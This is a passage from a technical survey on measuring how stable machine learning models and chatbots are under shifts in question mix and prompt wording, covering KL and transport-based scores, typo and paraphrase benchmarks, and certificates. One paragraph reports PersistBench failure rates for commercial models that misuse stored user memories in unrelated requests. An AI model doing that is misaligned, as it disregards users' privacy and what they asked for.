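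Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator specify a shift more precisely by naming the variables whose distribution must stay fixed and those whose distribution may change given the fixed ones. Their example is a diagnostic model that relies on a blood test. To learn how it would perform in a hospital whose doctors order the test less often, one should change how often doctors order the test and keep the mix of patients the same. When they let all the patients' features shift, the worst group also had a very different age distribution, which was irrelevant to that question. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to hold the shares of topics fixed and vary the mix of dialects within each topic. Otherwise, an apparent effect of dialect may come from differences in what the speakers ask about.

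#### Estimating the loss within groups

With two topics and thousands of questions, $\mu(z)$ is just an error rate per topic. With ten variables, or a continuous one such as the length of a prompt, most combinations occur once or never. Li and colleagues then fit a second model, $\hat\mu$, that predicts the loss from $Z$. If it memorised the loss of every test question, its predictions would be zeros and ones and the collapse would return. They avoid this by fitting it on one part of the data and applying it to another, in rotation. They also correct for its errors:

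$$\widehat W_\alpha=\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i}(\hat\mu(z_i)-\eta)_+\Big\}+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{worst}}\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(z_i)\big).$$

The last term compares actual with predicted losses on the questions in the predicted worst group. Under the paper's conditions, this term lets the estimate's error shrink at the standard rate of $n^{-1/2}$ even if the error in $\hat\mu$ shrinks only slightly faster than $n^{-1/3}$.

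Subbaswamy and colleagues use nearly the same expression but estimate the cutoff $\eta$ separately. Li and colleagues argue that errors in $\eta$ then carry over into the result and that the published proof is wrong. The first objection looks too strong. The true cutoff minimises the expression in braces, so a small error in $\eta$ has only a second-order effect, and the correction term averages to zero at the true $\mu$ for any cutoff. This does not settle whether the rest of the proof is sound.

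#### Tests against later data

Namkoong and colleagues applied the restricted KL score to a US health survey. They imagined an analyst in 2015 using 396 variables to predict whether a low-income person has visited a doctor in the past two weeks. They chose ten variables whose distribution might change, including gender, employment and Medicaid enrolment, and set the threshold at an error rate of 44%, about three times that of the best model. The unrestricted distances in the table are calculated from the error rates using the formula for 0/1 loss.

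| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Unrestricted KL divergence to 44% errors | Stability over the ten variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (LightGBM) | 14.87% | 0.244 | 0.638 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.240 | 0.965 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.234 | 0.709 |

Without the restriction, the boosted trees are the most stable model because they make the fewest errors. With the restriction to ten variables, they are the least stable. In the survey's data for the years up to 2018, their accuracy fell substantially while the other two models' accuracy held. The researchers traced this to a change in the distribution of the number of home visits by health professionals, a variable the boosted trees relied on heavily. The score was less informative about logistic regression and the random forest, which did about equally well in later years despite scores of 0.965 and 0.709.

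Li and colleagues ran a similar test on classifiers that assign satellite images to 62 kinds of land use. They compared four models on images from before 2014, where all were 59% to 61% accurate. They used a graded loss and grouped the images by metadata, such as region and cloud cover, and in a second version by true class as well. DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but CLIP WiSE-FT, a model first trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, had the lowest worst-group loss, and its lead grew as the groups became smaller. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was 56% accurate and the others 51% to 53%. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate and the others 31% to 33%.

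This is a modest success. The researchers had included CLIP WiSE-FT because earlier work had found such models robust, and picking the best of four is not very hard when one stands out.

#### What the evaluator has to know

Prompts usually arrive as bare text, without the labelled columns for age and employment found in a survey or the location attached to a satellite image. To restrict the groups, a chatbot's operator needs to know which variables are likely to shift, the value of each for every test question, and enough questions with each value to estimate the loss. The operator also has to assume that the kinds of questions within each group stay the same. If a recall makes refund questions more frequent, it may well also make them angrier and more complicated, and the old error rate of 30% would no longer apply. Subbaswamy and colleagues add that no reweighting can cover events missing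 from the data. For example, records from an emergency department don't show how a model would perform in intensive care.

Adding more variables does not avoid the choice. With enough variables, every question has its own combination of values, so each group contains one question and, under 0/1 loss, the score reduces to the error rate.

When a classifier assigns the topic labels, its errors can make a model look more stable than it is. Suppose the operator's classifier mislabels one in ten questions about bills as refunds, and one in ten about refunds as bills. Since questions about bills are nine times as common, half of the questions labelled "refund" are really about bills. The apparent error rate on refunds drops from 30% to 16%, and the distance to the 15% limit rises from 0.43 to 1.34, so the chatbot looks about three times as stable as it is.

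When there are no group labels, a program can infer groups from the data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) does this for models that make predictions from tables. It clusters the embeddings of the training examples within each class of answer, then treats each cluster as a group so that it can train against the worst one. An evaluator could compute $\mu(z)$ for such clusters in the same way. Prompt embeddings could also be clustered, but the clusters would probably follow topic more closely than dialect, so an operator worried about Scots speakers would have to find them some other way.

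## How little must the prompts themselves change before a model fails?

Rewording questions, unlike changing the mix of questions, can make a model fail on ones it answered correctly in the test. For each question, the smallest change that does this is the distance to the nearest wording that makes the model fail. Transport distance combines these distances into one stability score. Computing the score exactly would require trying every possible wording. Evaluators instead either search for rewordings that make the model fail, and may miss some, or prove that none exist within a certain distance, which is feasible only for small changes.

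### Why a search around each text is enough

The dual formula for worst-case risk replaces the search over distributions with a search around each text, at a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance. Half of its proof fits on one line. Take any distribution $Q$ within a transport distance $\varepsilon$ of the test distribution $P$, and a coupling $\pi$ that turns $P$ into $Q$ at an average cost of at most $\varepsilon$. Then for every $\lambda\ge0$,

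$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(z')]\le\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(z')-\lambda c(z,z')]\le\lambda\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{z'}\{\ell(z')-\lambda c(z,z')\}\Big].$$

So every $\lambda$, even a badly chosen one, gives an upper bound on the risk under any nearby distribution. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved the harder part, that the best $\lambda$ gives the worst-case risk exactly. They were interested in problems such as an insurer's chance of ruin, and much of the paper deals with continuity conditions on the cost and the loss. Texts are discrete, so every cost and loss satisfies these conditions here.

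Blanchet and Murthy assume a finite cost, but Liu and colleagues' cost for language models is infinite when a rewording changes the meaning. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) allows infinite costs. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the duality to several cost functions, each with its own budget, so an evaluator could set separate limits for typos and rephrasing.

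### With 0/1 loss, the budget goes to the questions closest to failure

Let $d_i$ be the distance from question $i$ to the nearest wording that the model gets wrong, with $d_i=0$ if it already gets the question wrong. Under 0/1 loss no other replacement is worth considering, so the dual becomes

$$\overline{R}(\varepsilon)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,1-\lambda d_i)\Big\}.$$

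This describes someone who has a total allowance of $\varepsilon$ for changing the prompts, uses $d_i/n$ of it to make question $i$ fail, and starts with the questions closest to failure. In the ten-question example, each fragile question has weight 0.1 and lies 0.1 from failure, so making it fail uses 0.01 of the allowance. An allowance of 0.02 makes two of them fail and raises the error rate from 20% to 40%.

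Stability is therefore a sum of the smallest distances. If $d_{(1)}\le d_{(2)}\le\dots$ are the distances in increasing order and $rn$ is a whole number,

$$S(r)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{rn}d_{(i)}.$$

For the ten questions and a threshold of 50%, this is $(0+0+0.1+0.1+0.1)/10=0.03$. Unlike KL stability under 0/1 loss, the score depends on more than the error rate. A model that also fails two questions, but whose other eight answers stay correct under any change smaller than 0.3, has a stability of at least 0.09.

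The budget limits the average movement, so an adversary can move some questions much further than others. To reach a 50% error rate, it moves three questions by 0.1 and leaves seven unchanged. If no question could move by more than 0.03, the error rate would stay at 20%, but a limit of 0.1 per question would allow 60%. An average budget suits a chatbot with a few users whose writing is very different from the test questions. A limit per question is more realistic if everybody's writing is slightly different.

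### Searching for a wording that fails

For text, the distances $d_i$ are hard to find. An evaluator of an image classifier can adjust every pixel slightly, using the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it grows fastest, to choose the adjustments. Words can't be adjusted slightly. An evaluator can still compute the gradient with respect to a word's embedding, but only with access to the model's internals, which companies that sell the use of their models usually withhold. Following the gradient may also lead to a vector that doesn't correspond to any word.

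A small change to a model's embeddings can do much more damage when its direction is chosen than when it is random. In *Breach in the Shield*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a few embedding coordinates while models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 82.3% on four subjects with unaltered embeddings and 81.8% after a random change. Accuracy fell to 73.7% when the researchers took the 0.1% of coordinates that scored highest on their sensitivity measure and moved them along the gradient. Testing with random changes can therefore miss most of the damage that a change of similar size can do. But nobody can type the altered embeddings as text, so the drop doesn't show that an equally harmful sentence exists.

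The altered question must also keep its meaning, or an apparent failure may be a correct answer to a different question. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions kept their meaning when words were misspelled, merged or split, or when function words were deleted. GPT-5 compared 2,400 altered questions with their originals and found five that had lost information needed for the answer. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" could change a question's logic, and deleting "of" or "to" could make a relation between quantities ambiguous. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

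Five losses in 2,400 is reassuring for random edits, but a search for failures will tend to collect the rare edits that changed the question, because it keeps any edit that makes the model's answer differ from the answer key.

Evaluators test only a handful of a question's possible wordings because there are too many to try. With five options for each of 20 words, a single question has about $10^{14}$ versions. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which generates paraphrases to expose factual errors, counts both the questions that fail under a single paraphrase and those that fail under at least one of five. Trying more paraphrases can only raise the count. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, one attempt would expose errors in 5% of questions and five attempts would expose errors in 23%. Evaluators also have no obvious way to pick out the harmful paraphrases in advance,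 since in *Hallucination-R1* those that caused failures were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that didn't.

A search over prompt changes can miss the most damaging ones, so it gives only a lower bound on worst-case risk. It can also overestimate, but never underestimate, how small a change is enough to cause failure, which makes a model look more stable than it is. Randomly sampled answers can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. If a model errs 5% of the time on a question, asking the *same* question five times produces at least one error in 23% of cases. To attribute errors to the wording, an evaluator should give the original prompt as many attempts as the paraphrases.

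### Proving that no nearby wording fails

A certificate is an upper bound on worst-case risk. It requires a proof that no wording within some distance of a question makes the model fail, and the budget formula then converts that distance into a bound on the error rate. Suppose someone proves that no wording within 0.08 of any of the eight questions the model answers correctly causes a failure. With a budget of 0.04, the error rate can then rise by at most $0.04/0.08=0.5$, to 70%. A search that finds harmful rewordings for only three of the four fragile questions shows that the error rate can reach 50%. The true worst case, 60%, lies between the two.

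Random masking is one way to obtain such a proof for a language model that chooses from a fixed list of answers. The system hides most of the words in a prompt at random, asks the model for its answer, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Suppose the prompt has $L$ words, each attempt shows $k$ of them, and an adversary replaces $r$ words. Whenever none of the replaced words is visible, the model receives exactly the same input as before. The chance of any particular answer can therefore change by at most

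$$\Delta=1-\binom{L-r}{k}\Big/\binom{L}{k}.$$

This again applies the total variation bound, here to the masked versions of one prompt. If the correct answer gets more than a share $\tfrac12+\Delta$ of the votes on the original prompt, it still has a majority after any replacement of $r$ words.

With 5 of 20 words visible, replacing one word shifts the vote by at most 25 points, so an answer with 80% of the votes keeps its majority. Replacing two words can shift the vote by 45 points, so the answer needs 95% of the votes. If three words are replaced, even a unanimous vote isn't enough for a guarantee. Showing fewer words strengthens the guarantee, but few questions can be answered from two words out of 20.

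The certificate also applies only to the voting system, which is slower than the original model and probably less accurate. The guarantee holds only with high probability because the evaluator estimates the vote shares from a sample. It covers replaced words but not insertions or deletions, and an ordinary paraphrase changes far too many words for it to cover.

A certificate against one replaced word also covers replacements that change the meaning. If "edible" becomes "inedible" in a question about a mushroom, the certificate guarantees that the system gives the same answer to both versions, when the answers should differ. A proof restricted to rewordings that preserve meaning would avoid this, but it would need a reliable definition of those rewordings.

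### What typos and paraphrases cost in practice

Most published tests apply a fixed kind of change to every question and report the new accuracy, rather than looking for the worst case. Their results are hard to compare because, as Kumar and Mishra (2025) note in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, the field has no standard definitions of robustness or shared metrics.

In one of the broader recent comparisons, Romanou and colleagues altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways and tested eight models on them. Their typo program had a 50% chance of damaging each word, a much higher error rate than most people's typing, but it left equations unchanged. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings from three annotators were in the top two grades of a five-point scale. The table shows selected results for prompts without example questions. Losses are in percentage points,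 and a negative loss is a gain.

| Model | Original accuracy | Loss from typos | Loss from random extra spaces | Loss from changed sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64% | 4.28 | 6.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97% | 9.32 | 4.50 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53% | 7.54 | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.41% | 7.49 | 5.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.48% | 9.32 | 9.42 | −1.78 |

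Typos hurt every model, while paraphrases barely affected most of them. But Romanou and colleagues point out that paraphrases written by a language model may standardise the wording and so make a question easier. Paraphrases written by people could well do more harm.

GPT-5 is an apparent but doubtful exception. It lost at least 3.5 points under every change except padding at the start and end of the prompt. Even spaces around punctuation lowered its score by 3.68 points, compared with 0.19 for Claude Opus 4.5. The losses were similar across very different changes, which suggests that something other than wording may have differed between the runs. This can't be checked because each condition was run only once.

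These figures also give a rough upper limit on transport stability. Romanou and colleagues embedded the original and altered questions and found an average cosine similarity of 0.962, a distance of 0.038, across all changes except paraphrases. Typos raised Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from 21.4% to 25.6%. An adversary could produce the same rise by altering only 4.28% of the questions, chosen from those that typos turned from right to wrong. If these lie at the average distance, the total movement is $0.0428\times0.038\approx0.0016$, so the model's stability at a threshold of 25.6% is at most about 0.0016. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because typos in half the words should move a question further than the average change.

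The net loss can also conceal changes that cancel out. For each question $i$, let $p_i$ be the share of its versions that the model answers correctly, and let $\bar p$ be the average of these shares. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the part of the variation in correctness that occurs between versions of the same question:

$$\text{brittleness}=\frac{\tfrac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

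If each of the ten questions has two versions, the original and the rewording at distance 0.1, then $p_i$ is 0 for the two failures, 0.5 for the four fragile questions and 1 for the four solid ones. Brittleness is then $0.1/0.24$, or 42%. The researchers found brittleness of about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They treat these values as upper limits because random variation between runs also contributes to them.

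Three kinds of word-level damage lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.79 points, and asking the model to reason step by step only reduced that loss to 2.38 points. Damaged prompts did far more harm when models had to write code. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, models copied the broken words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run.

#### Other tests, recent and older

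*Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French text and found smaller losses. At the highest intensity, keyboard typos were the most harmful change, lowering accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probability estimates did not necessarily degrade less. Gemma-3-27B even lost less accuracy from heavy typos than from light ones, while the probability it gave to correct answers got worse. 0/1 loss does not reflect this deterioration until it changes an answer.

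Smaller open models show no consistent pattern. In *LANTERN* (2026), Phi-4 lost 9.79% on a reasoning benchmark with noisy text, while LLaMA-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B improved slightly. Training may also matter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* that robustness tended to decrease as developers fine-tuned a model to follow instructions and human preferences.

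*PersistBench* (2026) includes a small test of paraphrasing on commercial models. The benchmark measures whether a model misuses stored memories about its user, for example by bringing them into unrelated requests. On 50 samples of that kind, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate was 36% before rewording and 34% after, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 68% before and 76% after. These net changes of one and four samples are too small to distinguish an effect of wording from chance.

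*E-Bench* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2023 by measuring how often GPT-4 judged their replies better than those of an older model. GPT-4's own win rate fell by 2.41 points under rewording and by 5.31 points with one typing error per ten words. When the researchers added typing errors to prompts they had already paraphrased, it fell from 94.25% to 58%. Romanou and colleagues also found that combined changes usually do more damage, with some pairs lowering Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by up to about 45%. Testing each change separately can therefore overstate a model's stability, because users who ramble often make typos too.

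### Measuring the change in the answers instead

All of these tests need an answer key. For open-ended questions, an alternative is to test whether changing the prompt changes the distribution of answers. Comparing one answer from each prompt would not work, because answers to the same prompt also vary. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, call their version distribution-based perturbation analysis.

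The method samples $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the altered one, embeds them and computes two collections of cosine similarities. $P_0$ contains the similarities among the original answers and shows how much they vary anyway. $P_1$ contains the similarities between original answers and answers to the altered prompt. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two collections,

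$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_0,P_1)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P_1\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P_0+P_1),$$

which, unlike KL divergence, is symmetric and always finite.

To test whether the effect could be due to chance, the method pools all $2k$ answers, then randomly splits them into two groups of $k$ and recomputes the divergence $B$ times. If $m$ of these splits produce a divergence at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+m)/(1+B)$. For example, with $B = 999$ and $m = 9$, the p-value is 0.01. The test shuffles whole answers, not similarities, because each answer contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent. The test requires no further calls to the model.

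In one experiment, the researchers put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question. They expected four medical roles not to change the answers and four other roles, such as comedian and child, to change them. GPT-4's answers did not change significantly for any medical role (effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25). They changed significantly for "comedian" (0.32) and "NeurIPS reviewer", a reviewer for an AI conference (0.28), but not for "child" or "robot from the future". Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, showed the reverse of the expected pattern, with significant changes for three medical roles and none of the non-medical ones.

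Whether a model counts as "robust" to a change can depend on the evaluator's choice of embedding, distance and prompt length, so it is uncertain how much these results reflect the models. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other embedding models, every role produced a significant change, including all four medical ones, although "comedian" and "child" still had the largest effects. Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the energy distance also made the changes significant for all eight roles. With prompts of 800 tokens or more, no role produced a significant change.

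A large change in the answers is sometimes correct. If a user replaces "edible" with "inedible", the answer should change, and medical advice should change when the prompt says that a patient's cholesterol has risen. The researchers therefore compared changes that should affect the advice, such as a different diabetes status, with changes that should not, such as a different name. A score of 1 means that the test separates the two kinds perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. A poster by Rauba and colleagues reports scores of 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.56 for Phi-3 mini and 0.43 for MagicPrompt. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected 23% of the relevant changes for Mistral 7B. Either the model ignored most of the clinical differences, or its answers differed in ways that the similarity scores could not capture, such as a single number in a dose.

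## How can one criterion cover both kinds of change?

An event such as a product recall can change both the mix of questions a chatbot receives and their wording. KL stability holds the wording fixed, and transport stability treats a change in the mix as users turning some questions into others, so neither measures the combination well. Blanchet and colleagues assign a penalty to each kind of change and look for the combination with the smallest total penalty that brings a model's risk to the chosen threshold. This takes little more computation than the separate scores, but the evaluator has to decide how much rewording is equivalent to a given change in the mix.

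### Giving each question a weight

*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) proposes one theory of distributionally robust optimization for both kinds of change. It extends optimal transport from moving items to moving pairs $(z,w)$ of an item and a weight. Every question $\hat z_i$ in a test of $n$ questions starts with weight 1, and a change turns the pair $(\hat z_i,1)$ into $(z_i,w_i)$. A weight of 2 means that users ask the question twice as often as before. The weights must average 1 because probabilities sum to 1. Without this condition, doubling all the weights would double a model's risk.

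For such a change, the stability criterion uses the cost

$$c\big((z,w),(\hat z,1)\big)=\theta_1\,w\,d(z,\hat z)+\theta_2\,\phi(w),\qquad \phi(w)=w\log w-w+1,$$

where $\theta_1$ is the price of rewording, $\theta_2$ is the price of reweighting and $d$ is the distance between two texts. The function $\phi$ is zero if the weight stays at 1 and positive otherwise. It is 0.39 for a doubled weight and 0.15 for a halved one. Since the weights average 1, the terms $-w+1$ cancel over the whole test. What remains is the average of $w\log w$, which is the KL divergence of the new weights from the old ones.

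The factor $w$ in the first term makes the cost of a rewording proportional to the share of traffic it affects. Without $w$, an adversary could reword a single question at weight 1 and then let it make up half of the traffic, with no extra cost for the rewording.

Stability is the lowest average cost at which the risk reaches $r$:

$$S(r)=\min_{z_i,\,w_i}\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\theta_1w_i\,d(z_i,\hat z_i)+\theta_2\,\phi(w_i)\big]\;:\;\frac1n\sum_i w_i=1,\ \ \frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i)\ge r\Big\}.$$

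The full definition uses a coupling, so it also allows one question's weight to be split between several wordings. It is equivalent to a change in two steps. The adversary first reweights the original texts, which turns $P$ into an intermediate distribution $\tilde P$ and adds a penalty of $\theta_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P\,\|\,P)$. The adversary then rewords them, which turns $\tilde P$ into $Q$ and adds a penalty of $\theta_1$ times the transport distance. The KL divergence stays finite because $\tilde P$ contains only texts from the original test, and the transport distance accounts for the new ones.

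Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues show that several older measures are special cases. An infinite cost for any change of text gives KL divergence and its relatives, and an infinite cost for any change of weight gives ordinary transport. They also recover entropic transport by requiring the weights to average 1 around each original item, not just overall. They point out that a coupling makes the worst case easier to interpret because it records what happened to each item. For a chatbot, that would be a list of altered prompts with new weights, which a person can read and judge.

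### Reducing the search to one unknown

The definition has a text and a weight to choose for every question, but the dual formula has only one unknown, $h$. It acts as a reward per unit of risk. For each question, let

$$g_h(\hat z)=\max_z\big\{h\,\ell(z)-\theta_1 d(z,\hat z)\big\}$$

be the most that a rewording can gain after its cost. Then

$$S(r)=\max_{h\ge0}\Big\{hr-\theta_2\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{g_h(\hat z)/\theta_2}\big]\Big\}.$$

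Part of the proof is short. Take any change that brings the risk to at least $r$, and write $\mathrm{KL}(w)$ for the KL divergence of its weights from the original ones. Then, for every $h\ge0$,

$$\text{cost}\;\ge\;hr+\theta_2\,\mathrm{KL}(w)-\frac1n\sum_i w_i\big(h\,\ell(z_i)-\theta_1d(z_i,\hat z_i)\big)\;\ge\;hr+\theta_2\,\mathrm{KL}(w)-\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,g_h(\hat z_i).$$

The last expression is at least $hr-\theta_2\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{g_h/\theta_2}]$, by the same argument that gave the dual for reweighting alone. Because $w$ multiplies both the loss and the penalty for rewording, the best wording of a question doesn't depend on its weight, so the search for each question's best wording can run separately.

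The duality theorem of Blanchet and colleagues covers other choices of $\phi$ and has a second unknown, $\alpha$, for the condition on the average weight:

$$S(r)=\sup_{h\ge0,\ \alpha}\Big\{hr+\alpha+\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\min_{z,\,w}\big\{c\big((z,w),(\hat z,1)\big)-\alpha w-h\,w\,\ell(z)\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The printed theorem has $+\alpha w$, but its proof uses $-\alpha w$, which is correct. The theorem assumes that

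- the set of possible pairs $(z,w)$ is compact,
- the loss is upper semicontinuous,
- the cost is continuous, and
- $r$ is below the highest loss that any input can produce.

For a finite test, most of these technicalities disappear because the problem becomes a kind of linear program. This helps because the paper's cost is infinite for any change of label and so isn't continuous. However, the appendix's version for finite tests requires $r$ to be below the model's *current* risk. The model would then already have passed the threshold, so its stability would be zero. The condition needed is presumably that some change of finite cost can raise the risk above $r$.

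With the alternative $\phi(w)=(w-1)^2$, both unknowns remain in the dual. A question's new weight is then a linear function of $g_h$, with negative values set to zero, so some questions can drop out of the test.

#### What happens at extreme prices

As $\theta_1$ goes to infinity, the penalty rules out any rewording, so the gain $g_h$ becomes $h\,\ell(\hat z)$ and the score becomes $\theta_2$ times the KL stability of Namkoong and colleagues. As $\theta_2$ goes to infinity, the logarithmic average in the dual becomes an ordinary average, and the score becomes $\theta_1$ times transport stability. When both penalties are finite, an adversary can still choose to make only one kind of change, so the combined score is never higher than the smaller of these two scores.

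#### The most sensitive distribution

The best value $h^*$ also determines the distribution that reaches the threshold at the lowest cost. Each question receives the wording and weight

$$z_i^*=\arg\max_z\big\{h^*\ell(z)-\theta_1d(z,\hat z_i)\big\},\qquad w_i^*\propto e^{g_{h^*}(\hat z_i)/\theta_2}.$$

Under 0/1 loss, the change to question $i$ depends on $d_i$, its distance from the nearest wording that the model gets wrong. If $d_i$ is less than $h^*/\theta_1$, the question changes to that wording, and if it is greater, the question keeps its text. The factor that multiplies a question's weight is largest for questions the model already gets wrong, and it shrinks as $d_i$ grows.

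### The cheapest way to fail five questions in ten

In the ten-question example, with a threshold of 50% and $\theta_1=\theta_2=2$, reweighting alone at a KL divergence of 0.223 gives a value of $2 \times 0.223 = 0.446$. Rewording alone at a transport distance of 0.03 gives $2 \times 0.03 = 0.06$.

For the combination, the dual under 0/1 loss is

$$S(r)=\max_{h\ge0}\Big\{hr-\theta_2\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\max(0,\,h-\theta_1d_i)/\theta_2}\Big\}.$$

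Rewording a fragile question costs $2\times0.1=0.2$ per unit of weight, so it isn't worthwhile while $h$ is below 0.2. Up to that point only the failing pair contributes, and the expression in braces rises with $h$. Above 0.2 it falls. The maximum is therefore at $h=0.2$:

$$0.5\times0.2-2\log\big(0.8+0.2e^{0.1}\big)\approx0.058.$$

At this value of $h$, the gain from rewording a fragile question exactly equals the penalty. The formula for $z_i^*$ then has two solutions, the original wording and the failing one, and the most sensitive distribution mixes them. In this mixture, the failing pair's share rises from 20% to 21.6%, and users ask the fragile questions in their failing form 72% of the time, which accounts for the other 28.4% of errors.

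The combination has a cost only 3% lower than rewording alone. It includes some reweighting because $\phi$ is very flat near 1, so the first small change of weight adds almost nothing to the cost. This is not true of rewording. If $\theta_1$ is more than about 13.9 times $\theta_2$, the change with the lowest cost leaves every text as it was.

Only the ratio of the two penalties, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, determines which change has the smallest total penalty, since doubling both doubles every total. Blanchet and colleagues fix the scale by requiring $1/\theta_1+1/\theta_2$ to equal a constant. The table sets this constant to 1, as does Li (2024), a coauthor, in the slides *Stability Analysis via Distribution Perturbation*.

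| $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Failing pair's share of traffic | Share of traffic reworded to fail | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 20% | 30% | 0.030 |
| 2 | 2 | 21.6% | 28.4% | 0.058 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 27.2% | 22.8% | 0.133 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 40.5% | 9.5% | 0.225 |
| infinite | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.223 |

The same model's stability ranges from 0.030 to 0.225 depending only on the penalties assigned to rewording and reweighting. Scores in different rows therefore can't be compared, and the range doesn't mean that the model is seven times as robust to reweighting as to rewording.

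The researchers also divide the rise in risk between the two kinds of change. They first substitute the reworded texts, keeping the original weights, and attribute the resulting rise to corruption. They attribute the rest to subpopulation shift. With both penalties set to 2, rewording accounts for 28.9 of the 30 percentage points and reweighting for 1.1. The division depends on the order, but only slightly here. If reweighting came first, it would account for 1.6 points.

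#### What the score still can't distinguish

For 0/1 loss, the score depends on the model only through the distances $d_i$, which capture the error rate and how far the other questions are from failure. Two models with the same distances therefore have the same score at every pair of penalties, even if they fail different questions.

Adding transport therefore doesn't solve the problem of implausible reweighting. An evaluator who wants whole groups to grow or shrink together can replace $g_h$ in the dual with its average within each group, but then has to choose the groups.

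### Tests on tables of people

Blanchet and colleagues tested the criterion on three prediction tasks with tabular data. Two used American Community Survey data on people in California, one to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000 and the other to predict whether a person on a low income has public health insurance. For each, they sampled 2,000 people for training and another 2,000 for evaluation. The third task was to predict which of 6,882 Brazilian COVID-19 patients would die, with half of the patients used for training and half for evaluation.

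The researchers searched for the worst alteration of each person by following the gradient of the loss for several steps, then adjusted $h$ and repeated the process. As with prompts, a search that misses the worst case makes the score too high.

They compared three ways of training a small neural network with 16 hidden units. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. Adversarial training minimizes the loss after the worst alteration of each example, minus a penalty for the size of the alteration. Tilted training minimizes the tilted risk, which gives more weight to examples with high losses. On the income task, both alternatives were markedly more stable than ordinary training. Adversarial training scored higher when the criterion put a small penalty on rewording (here, altering a person's features), and tilted training scored higher when it put a small penalty on reweighting. The other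 two tasks showed a similar pattern. Li goes further and calls adversarial training "not stable" under subpopulation shift and tilted training "not stable" under data corruption, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that both were more stable than ordinary training.

This result shows that the criterion behaves as intended, but it is unsurprising, because each method did best on the criterion that most resembles its own training objective. Adversarial training minimizes almost the same quantity as $g_h$, and the tilted risk matches the logarithm in the dual. A harder test would check whether the scores predict accuracy on data that actually changed. The survey covers every American state, so the researchers could have compared the scores with accuracy outside California.

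The threshold for the income task was also extreme. The researchers set $r=3$ for the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer. A model that always answers "50%" has a loss of 0.69, while a loss of 3 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 5%. The scores therefore measure how far the model is from being confidently wrong about most people, and most users would abandon a model long before it got that bad.

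The estimates also became noisier as $\theta_1$ grew. Repeated runs on the same evaluation data gave similar scores, so Blanchet and colleagues attribute most of the noise to the choice of sample. This fits the slow convergence that Namkoong and colleagues proved for KL stability with graded losses.

#### Finding sensitive features

An evaluator can measure how much a model depends on a single feature by giving changes to every other feature an infinite cost. The researchers calculated a score this way for each feature, using 0/1 loss, a threshold of 40%, $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.25$. A low score means that changes in that feature, together with some reweighting, easily produce errors.

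On the income task, the neural network was most sensitive to whether a person was recorded as American Indian. For logistic regression, a simpler model, this feature came second, after working in farming. The two models were 82% and 83% accurate. When the researchers then compared racial groups, the network was only 72% accurate for the worst-served group. They trained more networks adversarially, altering either all racial features or only the "American Indian" one. Altering only that feature improved the worst group's accuracy the most. On the insurance task, the same feature ranked third for both models, and altering it alone again gave the largest improvement.

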